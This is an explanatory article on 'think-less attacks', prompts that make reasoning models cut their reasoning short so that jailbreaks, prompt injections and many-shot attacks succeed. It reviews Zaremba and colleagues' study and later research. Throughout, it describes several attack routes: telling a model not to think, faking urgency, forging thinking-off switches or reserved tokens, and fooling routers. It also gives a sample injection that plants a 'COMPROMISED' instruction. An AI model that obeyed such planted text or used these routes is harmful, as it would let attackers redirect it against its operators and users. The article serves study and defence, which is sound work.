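# Think-less attacks: prompts that make reasoning models cut their reasoning short

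## What a think-less attack is

A think-less attack is text, written by an adversary, that makes a reasoning model skip or shorten its reasoning so that an attempt to misuse or mislead the model is more likely to succeed. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues named the attack in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025). They found that OpenAI's o1 models were, in many settings, harder to attack the longer they reasoned, so an attacker may benefit from shortening that reasoning.

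### The thinking block and how it ends

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. A reasoning model first writes a thinking block, where it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again, and then writes its answer. Given the question "What is 74 + 98?", a model might write in the block that 70 and 90 make 160, 4 and 8 make 12, and the total is 172, and then give "172" as the answer. Users often see only the answer.

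Reserved tokens separate the two parts. These tokens mark structure, such as the start of a conversation turn or the end of the thinking, rather than ordinary text. One opens the thinking block, another closes it, and the software around the model treats everything between them as reasoning.

Developers teach this format in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that the company rewarded the model for right answers and for putting its thinking between an opening and a closing tag. Neither reward specified how much thinking to put there. For the successor model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking and trained on them.

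So the model itself largely decides when to stop. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, call this a key property of reasoning models: the thinking typically ends when the model generates the closing token, and users have no direct control over the amount. "Decides" can mean something quite mechanical here. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the closing token is one of the candidates. Its probability at step $t$ is

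$$p_t = P(\text{close} \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the $r$'s are the reasoning so far. If $p_t$ were constant, the average length would be $1/p$ tokens: about 1,000 tokens at a probability of 0.001, and about 100 at 0.01. Real models are less even than that, since a good moment to stop depends on what the model has just worked out. But the formula does show where an attacker gets in. The prompt $x$ contains everything the model reads, including text from people whom nobody has reason to trust.

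Sometimes a model never produces the closing token. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that small thinking models from Alibaba's Qwen family reasoned indefinitely on a fair number of prompts and had to be forced out of the thinking block after 32,000 tokens.

### The reasoning an operator asks for and the reasoning that happens

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and researchers usually measure it in reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

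The requested reasoning level is the amount of reasoning a developer or operator asks for through a setting. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. The realised reasoning length is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes for a given input. An operator who sets "high" and gets back 40 reasoning tokens has a high requested level and a short realised length. This gap does not necessarily mean something has gone wrong, because current models are supposed to adapt how much they reason. *Steering thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the effort setting as "soft guidance" and explains that the model may answer a simple question with no thinking block.

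An empty thinking block does not prove that a model wrote no reasoning, because the model can reason in its ordinary answer instead. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched thinking off and examined what models wrote before their final answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit steps of inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions.

Budget forcing sets the length of a model's reasoning from outside, by ending the thinking block early or preventing it from closing. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique and illustrated it with the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". When the model counted two and was about to end its reasoning, the researchers replaced the closing token with the word "Wait", and the model recounted and found three. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the closing token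 themselves. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) did the same at budgets from 0 to 2,048 tokens, without telling the models the budget.

### Jailbreaks, injections and how researchers score them

Attackers usually use a think-less attack to help another attack succeed.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to break its safety rules. For example, a user who has been refused help with plagiarising undetected might disguise the request as a question about history. In a prompt injection, instructions meant to redirect the model are placed in material it reads, such as a web page, so the user may be innocent. Zaremba and colleagues tested this by giving a model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED" instead. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants the model to copy. For example,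 an attacker might list dozens of sums, each followed by the answer 42, in the hope that the model will also answer the next sum with 42.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the model to answer "42" and it does so in 30 out of 100 attempts, the rate is 30%.

### Three conditions

Zaremba and colleagues define the attack as an attempt to reduce the computation a model performs, "thereby increasing its susceptibility to errors". The "thereby" matters, and it is easy to lose. Spelled out, the definition has three conditions:

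1. An adversary wrote the text.
2. The text makes the realised reasoning length fall, while the requested level stays the same.
3. The attack succeeds more often because the length fell.

One of the study's test formats is a harmless example. The prompt starts with an instruction to ignore everything between two tags. The attacker controls the text between the tags. The real question, 74 + 98, comes after the tags, and the attacker wants the model to answer 42.

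Suppose the model usually writes 300 reasoning tokens on such a prompt and answers 172 (the token counts are invented). The attacker fills the passage with sums that all end in 42 and adds a remark that the question needs no working out. The model now writes 15 tokens and answers 42. If it had written its usual 300 with the same passage in the prompt, it would have returned to the instruction to ignore the passage and answered 172, so all three conditions hold.

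If the passage instead comes from a schoolteacher's worksheet that urges pupils to work fast, the model may cut its reasoning just as short and its answer may be just as wrong. This is a reliability fault rather than an attack because there is no adversary, though an attacker might learn from it.

Now suppose the attacker returns but leaves out the remark about not needing to work, so that only the sums remain. If the model writes its 300 tokens and still answers 42, the attack has worked without shortening the reasoning, and it is an ordinary many-shot attack. Other attacks have also succeeded without cutting the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues print a trace from one in which the adversary, with access to the model's internals, tuned a piece of the input numerically instead of writing words. The model solved an algebra problem correctly, got 259, observed that it should ignore the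 passage, and then answered 42. The researchers also checked whether their other attacks worked by reducing the amount of reasoning. In most cases the amount did not change significantly, and in some it grew.

The third condition can fail in two ways. The model may still answer 172 after writing only 15 tokens, because the sum is easy. Or it may answer 42 after 15 tokens when it would also have answered 42 after 300, which means the examples, not the short reasoning, caused the wrong answer. From outside, this second case looks like a think-less attack, because the reasoning block is short and the attacker got the answer he wanted.

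Telling the two apart takes a comparison. Let $m$ be the main attack (the sums ending in 42), $s$ the text meant to shorten the reasoning, and $L$ the realised length. The second condition compares average lengths with and without $s$:

$$E[L \mid m + s] < E[L \mid m].$$

The third holds the text fixed and changes only the length:

$$P(\text{success} \mid m+s,\ L \text{ as it fell}) > P(\text{success} \mid m+s,\ L \text{ restored}).$$

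Budget forcing can restore the length by keeping the reasoning block open until it is as long as it would have been without the attack. However, Muennighoff and colleagues found that suppressing the closing token too often can send a model into repetitive loops, so the extra tokens do not always contain further reasoning. Still, without some comparison of this kind, a higher success rate alongside a shorter block is only a correlation.

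Work that stops at the second condition causes a good deal of confusion. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to drop their reasoning whenever a planted trigger appears in the prompt. They report attack success rates approaching 100%, but they counted an attack as successful if the model's reasoning section came back empty. The tasks were mostly mathematics and involved no safety rules. The result is strong evidence that an adversary with access to a model's training can remove its reasoning, but it leaves open whether a jailbreak or an injection would then work more often.

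### What is not a think-less attack

In a think-less attack, the operator asks and pays for reasoning but does not get it. This differs from an operator turning reasoning off to save money. OpenAI's documentation recommends the "none" setting for tasks where delay is critical, such as voice and classification, and low effort where speed and cost matter. These settings may well leave the model as exposed as an attack would, but the operator chose them, can see them in the configuration, and can decide not to give the model sensitive tasks.

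The same goes for engineering methods that shorten reasoning for efficiency. *ThinkLess* (2025), whose name is almost the same as the attack's, describes one that inserts the closing token early to save tokens while keeping accuracy about the same.

Other attacks do the opposite of think-less attacks and make a model reason for too long. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes one that aims to increase the computation the model uses.

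### Three routes from text to shorter reasoning

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the 22 January post that announced the study, says that the company's control over how much the model thinks "is not perfect" and that an attacker can sometimes fool the model into not thinking. The study used a single think-less prompt, which human testers had found. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, regretted that the study contained no concrete examples. He also restated the underlying problem that a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of tokens. A request for less thinking can therefore arrive through any text the model reads, and there are three main routes.

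The simplest method is to say in ordinary words that a question is trivial, that time is short, or that only the bare answer is wanted. Developers have built models to respond to such language because doing so is useful. Anthropic tells its customers that whether Claude thinks on a given turn is "promptable", and that a short sentence at the end of a user's message can encourage or suppress thinking, though the effect can depend on the exact words. An attacker can try to exploit this feature by getting a similar sentence into the prompt.

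Another route is to imitate the formatting and switches that control thinking. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, can work with or without thinking. Operators can turn thinking off with a software setting that places an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn, so that the model goes straight to the answer, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. Thinking can also be turned off by a short command typed into the message itself. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the training format for this command: a user's query with the command attached, then an empty thinking block, then the response. The model has therefore learnt to associate a few characters of ordinary text with not thinking. According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), the software that formats prompts for GLM-4.6V-Flash, another open model, also turns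 thinking off by appending a command to the user's messages. Anthropic likewise writes the effort setting into the prompt. These examples don't prove that a forged switch in a web page would work, which depends on whether the model, or the software around it, can distinguish the operator's signal from a copy.

The last route targets a component outside the reasoning model. Some systems use a router, which reads the request and chooses which model will handle it, or whether the model should think first. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a research method of this kind, FlashThink, in which a second model reads the question and decides whether the main model may skip its thinking. In the paper's tests, that second model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Text that makes a hard or dangerous request look simple could, in principle, fool the small model into letting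 the main model skip its reasoning. FlashThink is an efficiency method and its tests involved no attackers, so for now the case for this route rests more on how such systems work than on any measured attack.

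## How the attack cancels the protection that longer reasoning gives

Shortening a model's reasoning helps an attacker only if the reasoning was protecting the model. Zaremba and colleagues spent most of their study examining whether reasoning provides this protection, and the think-less experiment comes near the end.

Making models larger had done little to help them resist attacks. The best available defence was adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks. Developers therefore have to know the attacks in advance, and attackers respond with new ones. Zaremba and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who specialises in such attacks: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere." They tried a more general approach, letting two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, reason for longer without any training against the attacks.

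### Tasks with one right answer

Most of the experiments use math problems, which include adding two-digit numbers, multiplying them, and solving harder problems from the MATH benchmark. The prompt has the format described earlier, and the attacker can write anything between the two tags except the closing tag. The attacker tries to make the model answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven.

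These tasks are deliberately artificial. Real safety policies are vague in places, so when a model gives a bad answer, it can be hard to tell whether it reasoned badly or the rule was unclear. Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to the law and the model to a judge, and they set out to test the judge. In the arithmetic tasks, the rule is in the prompt, and an answer of 42 for 74 + 98 is clearly wrong.

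They also list what a model needs to respond safely. It must separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data. Rules must exist, and the model must know them and apply them to each case, including strange cases that an adversary has constructed. They claim that longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

One trace in the appendix suggests how longer reasoning protects a model. The attacker had supplied 22 examples, each answered with 42, and the real question was 66 × 53. In its reasoning, the model went through the examples, noted that they were in the part it should ignore, went back and forth, and at one point wrote that the desired answer was 42. It then returned to the instruction, worked out the product in pieces and answered 3,498. If the reasoning had stopped halfway, the model might well have answered 42.

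### Attacker resources against defender compute

One axis of the main charts shows the compute the model spends on reasoning, and the other shows the attacker's resources, which are measured differently for different attacks. For a many-shot attack, the researchers count the tokens of examples. They also built an automated attacker, in which another reasoning model writes an attack, receives a description of how the target reacted and tries again, up to 25 times. For this attacker, they count the attempts. For attacks that tune part of the input numerically, the measure can be the number of tuning steps.

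On the mathematical tasks, the many-shot attack worked more often as the attacker added examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against numerically tuned inputs in nearly all tasks, although an attacker who used enough of these inputs, with no limit on their size, still succeeded almost every time. Attacks with these inputs require access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers do not have.

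More reasoning also reduced the success rate of prompt injection. When the model read a web page with planted instructions, the rate fell to zero in most settings as reasoning increased. When the model read a sequence of web results with the injection in the last one, the rate again approached zero once compute passed a threshold. Raising the number of injections from 1 to 256 did not help the attacker much, possibly because other messages came between the web page and the final answer.

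The attack's success rate sometimes rises with compute before it falls. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low compute and worked better with somewhat more, but its success rate then declined towards zero. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to do what the attacker wants, since it has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer by seven.

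A think-less attack can fail if it cuts the reasoning so short that the model can't carry out the attacker's goal. This isn't a problem when the goal is to make the model answer 42 or print a fixed word, because neither requires any reasoning. The attack is less suited to goals that require a correct calculation or a long series of actions. The results on tuned inputs are consistent with this, since the defender struggled most when the real task was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

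### Where more reasoning did not help

The automated attacker also tried to get help with harmful requests, such as how to write phishing emails. It succeeded within a few attempts however much the model reasoned. It often began by removing the harmful intent and asking for related information that the model is allowed to give anyone. The grading system compared the reply with the original harmful request and counted it as a success for the attacker, although the reply may not have violated OpenAI's policy. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the policy.

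Other results on harmful requests were better for the defender. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests and scored each request by the worst tenth of the model's responses. The scores improved almost steadily as compute increased.

An attacker gains little by shortening the reasoning where more reasoning makes no difference. If a request looks innocent and the policy allows an answer, the model will answer it whether it reasons for 20 tokens or 20,000.

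### Forty human attackers

Zaremba and colleagues also had forty red-teamers attack o1-preview at five requested reasoning levels. Red-teamers are testers who try to make a model break its rules so that its developer can find the weaknesses. They looked for violations involving erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremist content and self-harm. The red-teamers did not know which level they faced, and the researchers randomised the order.

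In the first phase, the red-teamers searched until they had 20 working prompts for each level. In the second phase, the researchers ran every prompt against the other four levels, so they tested each level with 80 prompts written for other levels.

| Requested reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
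| Transferred attacks that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

A successful attack took an average of 22.6 attempts at the highest level, about twice the 11.0 at the lowest. The levels in between are not in order, and the samples are too small to rank them. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an average based on 20 successes would have a standard error of a little over a fifth of its value. The difference between the highest and lowest levels would then be about twice its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

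The transfer figures for levels 1 and 5 come from different sets of prompts. Level 1 was tested on prompts written against the four higher levels, and level 5 on prompts written against the four lower ones. If it takes a stronger prompt to beat a model that reasons for longer, level 1 had the harder test. But 60 of the 80 prompts in each set were the same, so this probably explains only part of the gap between 36% and 19%.

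Longer reasoning helps less here than in the arithmetic tasks, where attacks often stopped working altogether. But this test is closer to what an operator would face, because people invented new attacks on real policies and expert human judges scored the results.

### The think-less experiment

All of these results are for a model that reasons about as much as the operator asked. However, the o1 models adapt their reasoning to the input, some of which the attacker writes.

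Zaremba and colleagues tested this with a prompt that human red-teamers had found. They added it to a many-shot attack with 64 examples, which was enough to beat the models when compute was low. For comparison, they ran a standard many-shot attack, whose examples showed a model doing what the attacker wanted. They ran both on o1-preview and o1-mini at a range of requested compute levels. Their summary of the experiments lists the think-less attack only under the mathematical tasks, so they seem not to have tried it with injected web pages or harmful requests.

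The charts plot attack success against expected compute, the amount of reasoning a given setting would normally produce. At each point, both versions of the attack are therefore tested at the same requested level of reasoning, and the difference in their success rates is what the attacker gains from the extra text.

Attacks with the think-less prompt consistently succeeded more often. The effect was strong on o1-mini, where the success rate rose by more than 25 percentage points in some settings. It was much weaker on o1-preview, though Zaremba and colleagues caution that other prompts might work on that model.

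They also measured whether the models really reasoned less. For each model they calculated

$$R = \frac{\text{compute without the think-less prompt}}{\text{compute with the think-less prompt}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the prompt did not change how much the model reasoned, and a ratio of 4 means the model did a quarter of its usual reasoning. A chart shows the ratios for all the datasets in the experiment. The prompt cut o1-mini's reasoning far more than o1-preview's, and the researchers conclude that this made o1-mini, the smaller model, more vulnerable.

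So the model that lost more of its reasoning also became easier to attack, which is consistent with the lost reasoning being the cause. However, the comparison covers only two models, which differ in other ways. The researchers also did not restore the missing reasoning while keeping the attacker's text in place, which would have tested the cause directly. The extra text may have affected the model in some other way, such as by making the attacker's examples seem more authoritative. A control prompt of the same length and tone that did not discourage reasoning would have helped rule this out.

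Still, the causal explanation is fairly plausible, because the earlier experiments used the same models and the same kind of task. In those experiments, the many-shot attack generally worked more often when the researchers lowered the requested reasoning level without a think-less prompt.

When the goal is to make the model answer 42, the standard examples in the appendix already include a remark that the user does not want the problem worked out. If the baseline used these examples, it already discouraged reasoning a little, so the experiment may understate the effect for that goal.

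### Were the other attacks think-less attacks in disguise?

Zaremba and colleagues raise the possibility that their other attacks also worked by shortening the reasoning. If so, longer reasoning would still protect a model, but an operator might be unable to get it, because any serious attack would cut the reasoning short.

In a comparison of reasoning with and without each attack, the distribution of reasoning length did not change significantly in most cases, and in some it shifted towards longer reasoning. An operator who asks for more reasoning will therefore usually get it, even under attack, unless the attack is designed to cut the reasoning short.

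### The protection written as a formula

Let $p(a, c)$ be the probability that an attack succeeds, where $a$ is the attacker's resources and $c$ is the length of the reasoning the model actually produces. On tasks with clear rules, $p$ on average rises with $a$ and falls as $c$ grows, once $c$ exceeds the minimum that some attack goals require. On a single input, however, unusually long reasoning can indicate that the attack is more likely to succeed, as Zaremba and colleagues also found.

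The operator does not choose $c$. He chooses the requested level $e$, and the model then writes

$$c = g(e, x),$$

where $x$ is the attacker's text. The probability of success is therefore $p(a, g(e, x))$. If we treat $e$ as a number that can vary smoothly, the effect of asking for more reasoning is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial c} \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial e}.$$

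The first factor is how much a little more reasoning lowers the attacker's chances. The second is how much more the model reasons when the operator raises the setting $e$. Raising the setting protects the model only if both factors are nonzero. An ordinary many-shot attack raises $a$, and the operator can counter it by raising $e$. A think-less attack changes $g$, and whether raising $e$ still helps depends on how $g$ has changed.

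Here is an invented example. Suppose that for some fixed attack the success rate halves with every 200 tokens of reasoning:

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{c/200}.$$

Suppose also that the model normally writes 400 tokens at the low setting, 800 at medium and 1,600 at high. The attacker can use one of two texts. The first halves the number of tokens the model writes, and the second makes it stop after 50 tokens at any setting.

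| Setting | Success with normal reasoning | Success with reasoning halved | Success with reasoning cut to 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% (400 tokens) | 50% (200 tokens) | 84% |
| Medium | 6% (800 tokens) | 25% (400 tokens) | 84% |
| High | 0.4% (1,600 tokens) | 6% (800 tokens) | 84% |

When the attack text halves the reasoning, the operator can compensate by requesting twice as much. An operator who accepted a 6% attack success rate at the medium reasoning setting can get back to 6% by switching to high. More generally, if the text leaves a fraction $k$ of the reasoning, the operator has to request $1/k$ times as much. The available settings limit this. A text that left a tenth of the reasoning would require ten times the usual amount, but the high setting here provides only twice as much as medium.

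When the attack text cuts the reasoning to 50 tokens, changing the setting does not help the operator, because the second factor in the formula, $\partial g/\partial e$, is zero. Even if the operator pays for the highest level available, the attack still succeeds 84% of the time.

The two cases look different in an experiment with several reasoning settings. In the example, halving the reasoning gives the attacker 25 extra percentage points at the low setting but only about 6 at the high setting, so raising the setting narrows the gap. When the attack cuts the reasoning to 50 tokens, raising the setting widens the gap from 59 points to 84. Zaremba and colleagues do not sort their results this way, and a gap of more than 25 points somewhere on a chart could come from either case.

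The ratio $R$ also can't show whether an attack shortens every response or only some of them, because it describes overall compute. Suppose the model runs at the medium setting and the attacker's text cuts the reasoning to 50 tokens in half of the attempts, with no effect on the rest. The average falls from 800 tokens to 425, so $R$ is about 1.9, almost the same as if every response were half as long. But the attack now succeeds 45% of the time instead of 25%. Switching to the high setting would lower that only to 42%, since half of the attempts would still end after 50 tokens. An operator needs the full distribution of lengths at each setting to tell the two kinds of attack apart.

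### What it costs each side

Finding a think-less prompt takes effort, and in this study it took human red-teamers, but once someone has found one, they can reuse it with almost no further effort.

If the operator responds by raising the reasoning setting, he pays for longer reasoning on every request from then on, because he does not know which ones contain an attack. In the example, moving from medium to high adds 800 tokens to each request without an attack. An attacked request at the high setting uses 800 tokens, half of the usual 1,600, which is no more than it would have used at medium without the attack. Nearly all the extra money is therefore spent on requests that were never dangerous.

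Zaremba and colleagues point out that an operator can vary the amount of reasoning between requests and save the highest levels for high-stakes work. This lowers costs, but it does not help if the attacker's text makes the model stop reasoning at a fixed short length.

A think-less attack lowers the operator's bill because the model writes fewer tokens, so he is unlikely to find it by looking for unexpected costs. He could detect it by checking for unexpectedly short reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues count this detectability as an advantage for the defender.

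Cutting the reasoning short can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. If attempts are independent, one success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At the high setting in the example, that is 256 attempts with normal reasoning and about 1.2 with the reasoning cut to 50 tokens. The benefit against real policies appears smaller, since going from the lowest level to the highest only doubled the number of attempts in the red-teaming results. A think-less prompt that undid all of that protection would roughly halve a human attacker's work.

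### How far the result reaches

The experimental evidence for the think-less attack comes from one prompt and two models, both of which OpenAI replaced long ago. Zaremba and colleagues did not publish the prompt, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test exactly. They also give few details about how they varied the compute. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, along with the unstated assumption that attackers cannot see the reasoning. OpenAI did hide the reasoning in the o1 models, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check what a shortened chain of reasoning still contained.

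The attack may also have been unusually easy at the time. In the post announcing the study, Zaremba and colleagues write that they had not explored teaching the model to use its compute wisely and "simply did the most naive thing". A developer who trained a model to keep reasoning despite such prompts might get a different result.

No one appears to have published a replication of the think-less experiment on a 2025 or 2026 model. Wu and colleagues extended the compute curves to 12 open models, but they set the reasoning length themselves instead of using an attacker's text to shorten it. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) covers some closely related attacks that make a model skip its reasoning by manipulating the reserved tokens around the thinking block.

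However, researchers have measured how attack success changes with the requested level on newer models. These results relate to the first factor in the formula, and they vary widely.

*Safety Paradox* (2026) tests a jailbreak called Posterior Attack on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with no reasoning, 91.2% at low effort (55 tokens of reasoning), 6.9% at medium (484 tokens) and 0.2% at high (3,843 tokens). On these figures, an attacker who cut the reasoning from 3,843 tokens to 484 would raise the success rate by about 7 percentage points, and cutting it further to 55 would add another 84. For GPT-5, low effort alone, at 595 tokens, reduced the rate from 99.0% to 33.7%.

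Reasoning effort made much less difference to prompt injection against a more recent model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections and used it against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. On the AgentDyn benchmark, single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. In the part of the benchmark that uses GitHub, a site for sharing code, the attacks worked slightly more often at high effort than at low. An attacker who got this model to reason as briefly at high effort as it does at low would gain about 2 percentage points overall. Stopping the reasoning altogether might gain more, but the experiment had no setting below low.

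Other results fall between these. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on harmful requests whose meaning the model had to piece together. The model's rate of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, then only to 92% at high. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that extra compute helps less when attackers can tune their inputs using the model's internals or use images as well as text.

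These figures are only a rough guide to what a think-less attack would achieve, because in each case the researchers changed the setting themselves. A model at low effort may have learnt in training to use its few tokens for what matters most, such as checking whether a request is harmful. A model that starts reasoning at length and is cut short by an attack may stop before that check. If so, 50 tokens of reasoning under attack would protect it less than 50 tokens at the low setting.

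## Urgency and instructions to answer at once

An attacker usually can't change the reasoning setting, so he has to shorten the reasoning through the prompt. The simplest options are to tell the model not to think or to say that time is short. Researchers have tested both on open reasoning models, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. In most of these tests, the models' output shrank by a fifth or less. The large reductions came from a setup that an attacker would find hard to copy.

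### Instructions not to think

As a baseline for their attack on training, Zhu and colleagues ended each prompt with one sentence telling the model to answer directly without thinking. They ran 1,000 prompts through five open models. Three were distillations of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on R1's output. The other two were QwQ, from the Qwen family, and Marco-o1, which builds on an older Qwen model. The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

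| Model | Responses with no reasoning | Average output, normal prompt | Average output, told not to think | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 7B | 0% | 1,957 tokens | 1,771 tokens | −10% |
| R1 distillation, 14B | 0% | 1,952 tokens | 1,561 tokens | −20% |
| R1 distillation, 32B | 0% | 1,820 tokens | 1,579 tokens | −13% |
| QwQ, 32B | 0% | 1,919 tokens | 1,619 tokens | −16% |
| Marco-o1, 7B | 56.2% | 889 tokens | 534 tokens | −40% |

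Zhu and colleagues call the instruction ineffective, but they count only empty thinking blocks as successes, so a shortened block counts as a failure. The output lengths show the instruction had some effect on all five models, although these lengths include the answer as well as the reasoning.

An operator could easily make up for a 10% to 20% cut by requesting 11% to 25% more reasoning.

Marco-o1 behaved differently. Only 43.8% of its responses still contained reasoning, so its average combines two kinds of response. If the instruction had no effect on the responses with reasoning, and they kept their usual 889 tokens, the others must have averaged about 257 tokens, which leaves room for some working in the answer itself. Marco-o1 may have had a weaker habit of reasoning, since it normally wrote less than half as much as the other models.

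This test used a single wording of one sentence, on models from the first months of open reasoning models. Newer models may well follow such instructions more readily, because some developers now let users control thinking in ordinary words, as Anthropic does with Claude.

### Telling a model that time is short

A model may infer that a user in a hurry wants less reasoning, even if the user doesn't ask for it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that models associate the length of a text with the time it takes to produce. When they showed QwQ-32B two conversations and asked which response had taken longer to generate, it chose correctly 91.5% of the time without any hints.

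The researchers then tested whether urgency makes models write less. Six models answered 2,017 questions from three sets: OpenBookQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions). The normal prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The urgent prompt added a sentence, drawn at random from a pool, saying the user was in a hurry. The researchers ran every model five times on each version.

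Nearly all the models wrote less under urgency. The average cut was 10.6% on OpenBookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA. But four of the six were ordinary language models, whose step-by-step working is part of the answer. These are the results for the two reasoning models:

| Model | Questions | Tokens, normal | Tokens, urgent | Change | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
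| R1 distillation, Llama 70B | OpenBookQA | 784 | 683 | −12.9% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| | GSM8K | 464 | 441 | −5.0% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| | GPQA | 5,106 | 5,065 | −0.8% | 33.8% | 38.0% |
| QwQ-32B | OpenBookQA | 793 | 695 | −12.3% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| | GSM8K | 759 | 655 | −13.7% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| | GPQA | 6,847 | 6,332 | −7.5% | 59.5% | 62.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the easier questions. On GPQA, Wang and colleagues report that five of the six models did better when the user was in a hurry. They list a 1.7% fall for the sixth, a small Llama model, but also give its accuracy as rising from 28.1% to 28.3%. They suggest that urgency steers models towards more efficient reasoning, with fewer unnecessary steps where they could go wrong.

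That explanation doesn't fit the R1 distillation very well. Its accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points, but it wrote only 41 fewer tokens out of more than 5,000, which is probably too small a cut to have removed many detours. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gain is about eight more correct answers per run, and QwQ's is about six. Some of this may be chance. If it isn't, the urgent sentence probably changed something other than the length.

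In another experiment, the urgency came from the model's environment. Wang and colleagues had models search an 8 × 8 grid for a hidden bomb, one step at a time. At each step, the model received a map, a signal from the bomb and the number of seconds left. Its reasoning used up that time, so 500 tokens might take five seconds off the clock. QwQ wrote less and less per step as time ran down. When the researchers replaced the bomb with a treasure and removed the time limit, its reasoning stayed about the same length from step to step.

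The countdown reached the model as information about its environment, so this experiment is closer to a prompt injection than the urgent questions are. A web page or a tool's output could contain a false countdown. In this experiment, however, the clock was real and reasoning less was the right response. A model might react differently to a countdown on a page it has no reason to believe.

### A speed-up message in the middle of the reasoning

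Urgency can do much more damage when it arrives after the model has started reasoning. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's reasoning as it solved a problem normally. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who extended the compute curves to open models.) They then cut the recording partway through, for example at 30%, inserted a message and let the model continue.

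In the speed-up test, the model could continue reasoning for any length of time. The researchers wrote the inserted message in the model's own voice, saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible and that it would finish promptly. The system prompt, which carries the operator's instructions, had also told the model that the user might interrupt and that it should speed up if that happened.

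Some models stopped reasoning almost immediately. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and define it as closing the thinking block after using less than 1% of the remaining context, the space left for further text. If a model has room for 30,000 more tokens, stopping before 300 counts as panic. The 1% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but thresholds from 0.5% to 2% gave similar results. When the researchers labelled 50 responses by hand, their labels matched the rule's 90% of the time.

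On easy mathematics, the models did about as well with the message as without it. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues found that panic, in which a model stops reasoning altogether, accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the message came 30% of the way through. They also attribute up to 80% of the loss in performance, which is a different measure, to panic.

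The panic rate for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open model, depended on the task and on when the message came:

| Reasoning already written | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Cutting reasoning short can harm a model's answer even when the model has nearly finished. In one example, a GPT-OSS model was working out the chance that someone who has won a lottery prize has won the grand prize. It had already counted 115 winning draws, exactly one of which wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. When the message arrived, the model closed its thinking at once and repeated the whole calculation in its answer. It again got 115, but gave the final result as 1/105. A few more tokens of checking might have caught the error.

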